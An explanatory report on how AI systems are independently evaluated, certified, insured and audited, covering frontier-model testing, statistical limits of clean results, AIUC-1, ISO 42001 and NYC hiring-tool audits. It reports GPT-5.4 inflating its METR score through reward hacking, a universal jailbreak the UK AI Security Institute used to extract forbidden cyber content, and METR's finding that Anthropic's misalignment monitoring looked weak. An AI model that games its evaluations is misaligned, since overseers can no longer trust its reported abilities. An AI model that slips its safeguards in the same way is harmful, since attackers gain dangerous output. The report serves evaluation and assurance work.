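The developer sets the dates and any limits on use, which together can leave little room for testing. Suppose the testers have three days, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra, each task takes an AI agent eight hours, and the developer allows ten runs at a time. The testers can finish 90 runs if nothing breaks. At three attempts per task, that covers 30 tasks and leaves no time to repeat the work if they discover a mistake in their set-up.

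METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. More time would not have fully solved the problem, because METR was reaching the limits of its method as well as working within a short testing window. An interval that wide would be of little use in deciding whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold.

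Evaluators normally choose the tasks and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. These choices and the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) can change the result a great deal. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyber ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI recommends reporting it as one. OpenAI now also advises evaluators on how to get the best out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The advice is useful because the developer knows its models best, but an evaluator that used only the developer's set-up would miss whatever the developer had not thought of.

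Scores can also be too high. On METR's first pass, GPT-5.4 appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the successful runs and found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, which researchers call reward hacking. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In other cases, test questions have leaked into the training data, so the model has memorized the answers. Some tasks are also broken, for example because a file is missing or the marking scheme rejects a correct solution. Checking for these problems takes staff time, and a hurried evaluator will be tempted to skip it.

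Developers often keep adjusting a model until release, so it may change while testers are working. Testers who spend most of their window on one version may have only hours with the one that customers get. Results from the earlier version are still partly informative about the later one, but how much depends on what the developer changed, which the testers may not know. Testers should therefore name the exact version they tested and repeat at least part of the work on the final model. Brundage and colleagues go further and want audit findings to carry explicit conditions, so that they lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

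### How much a clean result proves

If the laboratory testing the hospital's chatbot runs 300 realistic conversations and sees no dangerous advice, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

If each conversation has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

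| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations would still get through 300 test conversations without a failure about 74% of the time. For harms that matter even at a rate of one in a million, this kind of testing is impractical, and evaluators need other evidence, such as how the safeguards work.

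The formula also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other, and testers can easily break the second condition without noticing. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the chatbot nearly always behaves the same way in all ten attempts at a scenario. The test then contains about 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 10%. Splitting the trials between versions also raises the limit. If testers run 150 trials on an old version and 150 on the released one, the limit for the released model is 2% unless they can show that the versions behave alike.

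An attacker's attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works. Even an attacker who never learned anything would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts against a system that fails 1% of the time. A real attacker needs only one success, because the same trick may then work nearly every time. The 3/n bound therefore doesn't limit how often an attacker will succeed.

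The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows how much more expert red-teaming can find than a fixed set of test requests. Its red team found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the safeguards, that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The model could have had a perfect score on a fixed test that asked the same requests plainly. The team then built a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long conversations.

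A fixed test set is still better for measuring rates and comparing models. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new software, it reran models to keep the results comparable. A red team's results are better expressed as the effort a successful attack takes than as a percentage. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average. Reporting that the model resisted 98% of attacks makes the same result sound much more reassuring.

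When a red team gives up after two weeks, the result shows only that those people, with those tools and that budget, did not get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI argues that testers should have resources matching those of the attacker described in the claim being tested, since too little effort understates the danger and an unrealistically large budget can overstate it. This is right in principle, but nobody knows exactly what a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would spend.

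### Corrections, report and publication

Developers normally see a draft of the report. This catches errors, because outsiders misread internal documents and may not know that a system has changed. Brundage and colleagues include this review in their proposal as a matter of fairness, on the condition that the company may correct facts but not put pressure on the conclusions. Facts and conclusions can be hard to separate in practice. For example, "the monitoring is weak" is partly a statement of fact, and a developer can object to it in good faith.

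Outside evaluators also correct developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of the model, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

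Anthropic planned to revise the report. If a reviewer comments only on the corrected text, readers never find out what was corrected. METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. METR (2026) had done the same for the sabotage report in March, separately reviewing the versions dated 11 February and 3 March. This takes little extra work, and other evaluators could copy it.

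The evaluators write the report, and a good one contains enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to judge the result. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the claim being tested, the type of tasks, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking. Some of these details are sensitive, so the evaluators and the developer have to negotiate over them.

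A developer may have the right to veto an evaluation report's publication or to redact passages from it. Redacting a key passage can change what readers conclude, so METR adds a statement on whether the missing material mattered, though readers have to take its word for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers one month at four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report explicitly notes it.

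### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

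Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on several claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that Anthropic doesn't know about, that the kinds of misalignment already found should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the last claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, a look at how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Monitoring and other safeguards add a further layer of protection, but the report rates them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment.

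METR's reviewers had outside-the-box access and worked entirely from one long document, Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but changed none of its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the models' training or to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Their endorsement is much weaker than the shared conclusion suggests, because the argument from limited ability will no longer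 hold once models improve enough, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The reviewers could report that conclusion, which is valuable, but outsiders cannot judge whether the examples justify it.

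Anthropic had announced new terms five days before the review appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the older terms and had none of this access.

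The first results came out on 5 November and concerned a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was awkward for the company.

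According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The November assessment drew on far more evidence than the October review, which used a single document and had no redactions, but it could show readers much less of that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

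## Certification sold to reassure customers and insurers

Companies often buy AI certificates that no law requires, because cautious customers want them. A hospital's purchasing office may refuse to sign until someone outside the vendor has checked its chatbot, and a vendor trying to sell to twenty hospitals would rather pay for one check than answer twenty questionnaires. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes procurement teams beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, investors who want assurance evidence before they invest, and insurers who consider it when deciding what to cover. techUK is a technology trade body that is helping to build the assurance profession, and it gives no figures for this demand.

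A vendor in this position would probably consider three products.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How a company manages AI | A supplier's controls over its information systems | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who does the work | An accredited certification body | A licensed accountant | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm checks the controls |
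| Required tests of the AI's behaviour | None | None | At least every three months |
| What the vendor receives | A certificate | A report with the accountant's opinion | A report and a 12-month certificate |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI and does not measure how a model behaves. The standard dates from December 2023 and describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews that a company uses to control its AI.

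The vendor builds this system first. It decides which products to include, names the people responsible, assesses the risks to patients and to itself, and chooses controls, such as a rule that a nurse reviews every report of a wrong answer within two days. The vendor then audits itself, and its managers go through the findings. TrustAI Consulting's *AI Governance FAQ* allows 12 to 18 months for a company starting from nothing.

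A certification body then audits the vendor in two stages, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and check the design of the system. They would look for the two-day rule and someone responsible for it. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what the documents describe. *ISO 42001 Audit Evidence*, a guide for British companies, describes interviews and sampled records. The auditors might visit the vendor's office, talk to the nurse and pull 20 reports from the log to see when she dealt with them. The guide gives 4 to 12 weeks as the usual gap between the stages, which companies use to fix problems found in stage 1.

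The certificate normally lasts three years. Each year the auditors come back for a shorter surveillance audit, in which they sample parts of the system and check that the vendor has dealt with earlier findings. At the end of the three years, they do a fuller audit to renew the certificate.

This process doesn't require anyone to ask the chatbot any questions. The vendor could receive 400 reports of dangerous advice in a year and still comply with its two-day rule if the nurse handled each one on time. The standard calls for companies to monitor their systems and correct problems, so a good auditor would ask why there were so many reports. But it sets no failure rate above which a product can't be certified.

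TrustAI Consulting, which sells help with preparing for certification, gives a rough estimate of $15,000 to $50,000 or more for the certifier's fee, and about 40% of that for each surveillance audit. With two surveillance audits, the three-year total would be $27,000 to $90,000 or more. The firm estimates that help from consultants costs another $50,000 to $200,000, so a company may pay more to prepare for the audit than for the audit itself.

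The supply of certifiers is also new. ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own the following May.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

SOC 2, an accountant's report on a supplier's controls, is older and more familiar to purchasing departments. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the institute opened a consultation in October on changing the criteria.

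An accountant doing a SOC 2 audit could check that only authorised staff can change the hospital chatbot's instructions, but would not normally check whether a patient can talk the chatbot into ignoring those instructions. AIUC-1 is meant to cover this kind of trick, called prompt injection, among other risks.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard with about 50 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some require documents, such as a plan for what to do when the AI fails, and others require tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for third parties to test at least every three months for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception, and another for them to test for answers outside the agent's intended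 scope. The harmful-output tests would catch a chatbot that recommends a double dose of painkiller only if the testers tried prompts that led it to do so.

Certification takes about 4 to 8 weeks according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), and 4 to 10 weeks according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which holds the certificate. In Sigman's account, the vendor chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its controls and helps fix them. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic threats, and an audit firm examines the evidence on the controls. Schellman, the first firm to do these audits, collects the evidence and writes a detailed report, while AIUC issues the certificate. BSI also offers the audit of controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

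The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Mindgard, which sells testing software, points out that many are variations on the same attack, for instance in another language or hidden in a document the agent reads. They therefore give much less information than 5,000 independent trials would. Mindgard also reports that AIUC publishes no list price and no procedure for when a certified agent fails a quarterly test.

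In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Desai (2026), whose firm audits against AIUC-1, explains in *Schellman CEO* that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The two complement each other because SOC 2 covers controls such as who may change a chatbot's instructions, while AIUC-1 tests whether the chatbot resists attacks or invents a dose. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. "Comprehensive" overstates its scope, because the hospital would still learn little about how the frontier developer trains and protects the underlying model.

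The word "independent" also needs some qualification, because Sigman says AIUC helps a vendor fill gaps and then runs the tests. The separate audit firm is a partial safeguard, though the vendor chooses that firm and AIUC accredits it.

The certificate's scope may matter even more to the hospital. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. A vendor could certify a version that answers questions about appointments, then sell the hospital one that answers questions about medication. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, data and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

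### How an insurer could use the tests

AIUC's founders started from insurance. Goldman (2025) reports that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, expected insurance for AI agents to be mainstream within a few years, because an agent that promises to do the work creates a bigger liability. In principle, a test result lets an insurer charge careful vendors less:

Premium = conversations per year × failure rate × claims per failure × cost per claim × 1.5

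The last number, assumed here, covers the insurer's expenses, capital and profit. Suppose the hospital's vendor tests its chatbot on realistic conversations, improves it and retests it.

| | First test | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Rate of dangerous advice | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures per year | 100 | 40 |
| Claims, at 1 per 100 failures | 1 | 0.4 |
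| Expected cost, at £20,000 per claim | £20,000 | £8,000 |
| Premium | £30,000 | £12,000 |

The vendor saves £18,000 a year, which may well pay for the retest. *Why You Should Join*, a promotional profile of AIUC, describes cover of up to $50 million, with premiums that depend on audit results and change with the quarterly retests.

But the insurer doesn't know most of these numbers, and even the failure rate is hard to measure. In a test of 5,000 realistic conversations, the original chatbot would fail 2.5 times on average and the improved one once. In about 29% of such tests, the original would by luck fail no more than once, and the insurer would give it the discount anyway. Also, AIUC-1's scenarios are attacks, so a chatbot that fails 1% of them doesn't necessarily fail 1% of patients.

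Insurers can learn how many failures lead to claims only from experience. If 1 failure in 20 led to a claim, instead of the assumed 1 in 100, the original chatbot would cost the insurer £100,000 a year against a premium of £30,000. No test of the chatbot would reveal the mistake, because the claim rate depends on what patients do with bad advice and how often they sue.

Insurers accumulate claims data slowly. Fifty vendors like the improved one would produce about 20 claims a year, but chance could easily make it 12 or 29. By the time the insurer had several years of claims, the vendors would have changed models several times. Insurers could instead estimate losses from simulated failures, and AIUC and Schellman discuss such "synthetic loss data" in the podcast *AIUC-1*. Simulation is a reasonable way to start, but someone still has to guess how failures turn into claims.

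Correlated losses are a more serious problem for the insurer. Suppose it covers 100 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay £1 million a year and will pay £5 million or more only about once in 300 years. If all 100 vendors' agents run on the same frontier model and one flaw in that model triggers every loss at once, the insurer still expects to pay £1 million a year, but it has a 1% chance of paying £100 million. It needs far more capital to survive that year, and will charge for it. Testing each agent separately doesn't remove this risk, because a flaw that the tests miss in one agent may be present in all of them.

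Insurers can cap their total payments or exclude some losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts one may need a separate AI policy to cover the gap. Exclusions also make premiums a worse guide to safety, since a low premium may mean that the agent is safe or that the policy excludes expensive accidents.

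### Policies on sale

By 2025 some insurers had begun to offer AI policies, as Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reported. In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that it covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements the AI presents as fact), data leaks and unauthorised advice. The hospital's main worry is an injured patient, so it would have to check whether such a policy covers bodily harm.

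In August, Lovable, whose software lets people build applications by describing them, obtained the AIUC-1 certificate. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that customers who use a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. But Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy once certified. The hospital should therefore ask for the policy and not assume that the certificate includes one.

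Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* describes a competing start-up that measures an agent's risk while the agent is running and pairs this with insurance. Continuous measurement would deal with one weakness of quarterly tests, that an agent can change the day after it passes.

Supporters of insurance hope it will make assessors strict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers stand to lose money if they misjudge risk. AIUC's founders similarly argue that losses will hurt their company if it certifies bad agents.

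That incentive is weaker than it sounds, because AIUC has much less at stake on each policy than an insurer using its own capital. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies and earns a commission, while licensed partners, reportedly including the insurer Beazley, pay the claims. If the commission were 15%, a plausible figure, AIUC would earn £4,500 on a £30,000 premium, and the partner would pay a £1 million claim. Large losses could still hurt AIUC, because its commission may partly depend on them and a partner that lost money would presumably leave.

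### Do buyers reward better certificates?

Vendors clearly think buyers reward certification. Stan describes Lovable's certification as one of three announcements aimed at getting its product past procurement teams. Some start-ups were less sure at first. Konrad (2025) found mixed reactions among founders in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, published the week AIUC launched.

AIUC-1 has spread since then. KPMG, which has had its own AI system certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) records a certified sales-coaching product from July 2025. With ElevenLabs, Fieldguide and BlackLine, that makes at least nine certified companies, and the total is probably higher.

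Many of the announcements claim that a company is the first of its kind to be certified. Lovable is described as the first coding agent platform, KPMG as the first Big Four firm, and Fieldguide (2026) as the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, while *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes BlackLine as the first "agentic financial operations platform". These claims suggest that certification still sets a vendor apart, since being first is worth advertising only while most competitors are uncertified, but they don't show that vendors need it to make a sale.

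The strongest sign of interest from buyers is probably the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. KPMG says it includes more than 250 security leaders from large American companies, the kind of people who approve or block purchases. Joining commits them to very little, so better evidence would be contracts that require the certificate, or sales that a vendor lost because it lacked one.

None of this shows that buyers reward *better* certificates. A vendor that only just passes displays the same badge as one that passes easily. Buyers could tell the two apart by reading the full report, but it runs to about 100 pages, and the badge appeals to a busy purchasing office partly because it saves that reading. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants avoided poor AI systems when they could see accuracy scores, but a certificate gives the hospital no score to compare.

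If buyers check only whether a vendor has the certificate, vendors have a reason to get it in the quickest and cheapest way. Zeltser reports that this has already happened with SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the scheme's credibility. The same could happen to AIUC-1 as more firms offer the audit, although AIUC's control of the technical tests should make those tests harder to weaken.

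Companies can also hold more than one certificate. Fieldguide has ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates, as well as a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, because ISO 42001 covers the company's management and AIUC-1 covers the agent. This is sensible advice for the hospital, but of the three documents, only AIUC-1 directly tests whether the chatbot gives safe advice.

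The vendors' announcements show that the agents passed their tests, but not whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones once customers are using them. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per million conversations for certified and uncertified agents doing the same job. It would also have to account for careful vendors being more likely to apply for certification, since their agents might have failed less often anyway.

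Insurers are an obvious source of such data, but AIUC sells its insurance to certified companies, so its insurance claims will provide little information about uncertified ones. AIUC could more easily publish how many certified agents fail a quarterly retest and how serious the failures are. Buyers could then see whether vendors ever lose their certificates because of a retest.

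## Legally required checks on AI products

A law can require companies to buy checks that their customers haven't asked for. Since July 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software, but few employers have published one. The EU's AI Act sets much broader requirements for hiring software, but lets the software's makers check their own compliance.

### New York's bias audits

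The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that helps screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

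The audit centres on one calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Then:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

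American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold or any other. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

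Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In an example in the city's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such noisy figures but means the smallest groups may not be checked.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are selected at a third of the men's rate.

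### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It doesn't need one if it gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, as long as it never lets the score overrule them. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

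Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, held between July and December 2023. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some auditors first had to answer clients who asked whether an audit was worth the money. A company that concludes it is not covered needs no auditor, and the law gives job applicants no formal way to challenge that conclusion.

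Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. An impact ratio below 0.8 can help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a discrimination case. Fines under Local Law 144, by contrast, are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that continues for a year. If an employer thought it had a 1 in 200 chance of paying that much, the expected fine would be about $2,700, and it could easily decide that a lawsuit was the greater danger.

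### What a missing audit shows

The best-known test of compliance is Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

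The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, may have hidden a bad result, or may have posted the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

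Suppose 40 of 1,000 employers publish audits. If the law covers 100 of the 1,000, 60 employers are breaking it, and if it covers 500, 460 are. The employers' websites look the same in both cases. A missing audit is strong evidence of a violation only if there is other evidence that the employer relies mainly on the tool, such as the employer's written scoring rules, which job seekers can't normally see.

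The employers' explanations suggest that the definition is the cause. Of 26 that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. These answers come from a small, self-selected group, and the original sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so neither gives a reliable rate for the whole city.

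The published results also give too favourable a picture. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

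*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit contains many ratios. Even at the earlier rate of 9 in 386, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have nearly a 40% chance of including one below 0.8.

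The collection also shows that the market was small. The 116 audits appeared in 44 reports by 11 auditors, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The search found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a visible follow-up in 2024, so annual repeat business was also weak.

### How much the audits establish

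Even a published audit may reveal little about how an employer treats applicants. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

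In the worst case, where all the applicants whose details are missing belong to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That is unlikely. If those applicants resemble the ones whose details are known, the figure is 28%, which is still far too high to call the tools free of bias.

Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, so an audit may contain very little data about the employer that posts it. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Some audits used randomly generated candidate scores, and such an audit can meet the law's requirement while providing no information about the tool.

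Auditors often struggled to get real data. The employer must obtain the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data, and the law does not require the vendor to hand it over. One auditor reported having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors, and said the rules on choosing data were so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave excellent results. Others reported that auditors often guessed race or sex from names, although the rules forbid it, and that one client with no data on sex had assumed an even split.

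Auditors reported that the law had some benefits, giving companies a reason to document their systems and leading some to start discussing how to use AI responsibly. Some audit firms found that advising companies on such wider questions paid better than the audits. But the audit requirement is weak, and this advisory work does little for rejected applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached the right people. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the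 law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Comptroller also rechecked the city's examination of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the city had found one. These concerned the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the companies had published their results. City staff had made little use of their own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office.

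The 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers already knew had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city checked published audits poorly, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit. The 17 potential violations are also unproven.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these audits, report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor annual audits and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The city argued that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a system that loses three-quarters of test complaints is unlikely to produce such evidence.

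Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The agency's recent initiatives cover pricing, subscriptions and customer service as well as algorithmic decision-making, so hiring tools may get only part of the new staff's attention. More inspectors would catch employers that ignore the law but couldn't act against those that rearrange their hiring to fall outside it.

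### Who checks high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act places its main product duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. This avoids the problem in New York, where employers are responsible for software they did not build. The Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security for systems it classes as high-risk. General-purpose models have separate rules.

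Many high-risk systems don't need an outside check. The alternatives to self-assessment involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the routes are:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores people's credit | The provider |
| Remote face recognition that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
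| Remote face recognition that doesn't, or for which no such standards exist | A notified body |
| AI in a medical device that already needs outside assessment | The notified body that assesses the device |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed compliant. For face recognition used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator replaces the notified body.

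A provider that assesses its own hiring tool checks its quality management system and technical file against the EU AI Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The assessment covers much more than an impact ratio, but no outsider has to review it before the tool goes on sale. A regulator may inspect the tool later.

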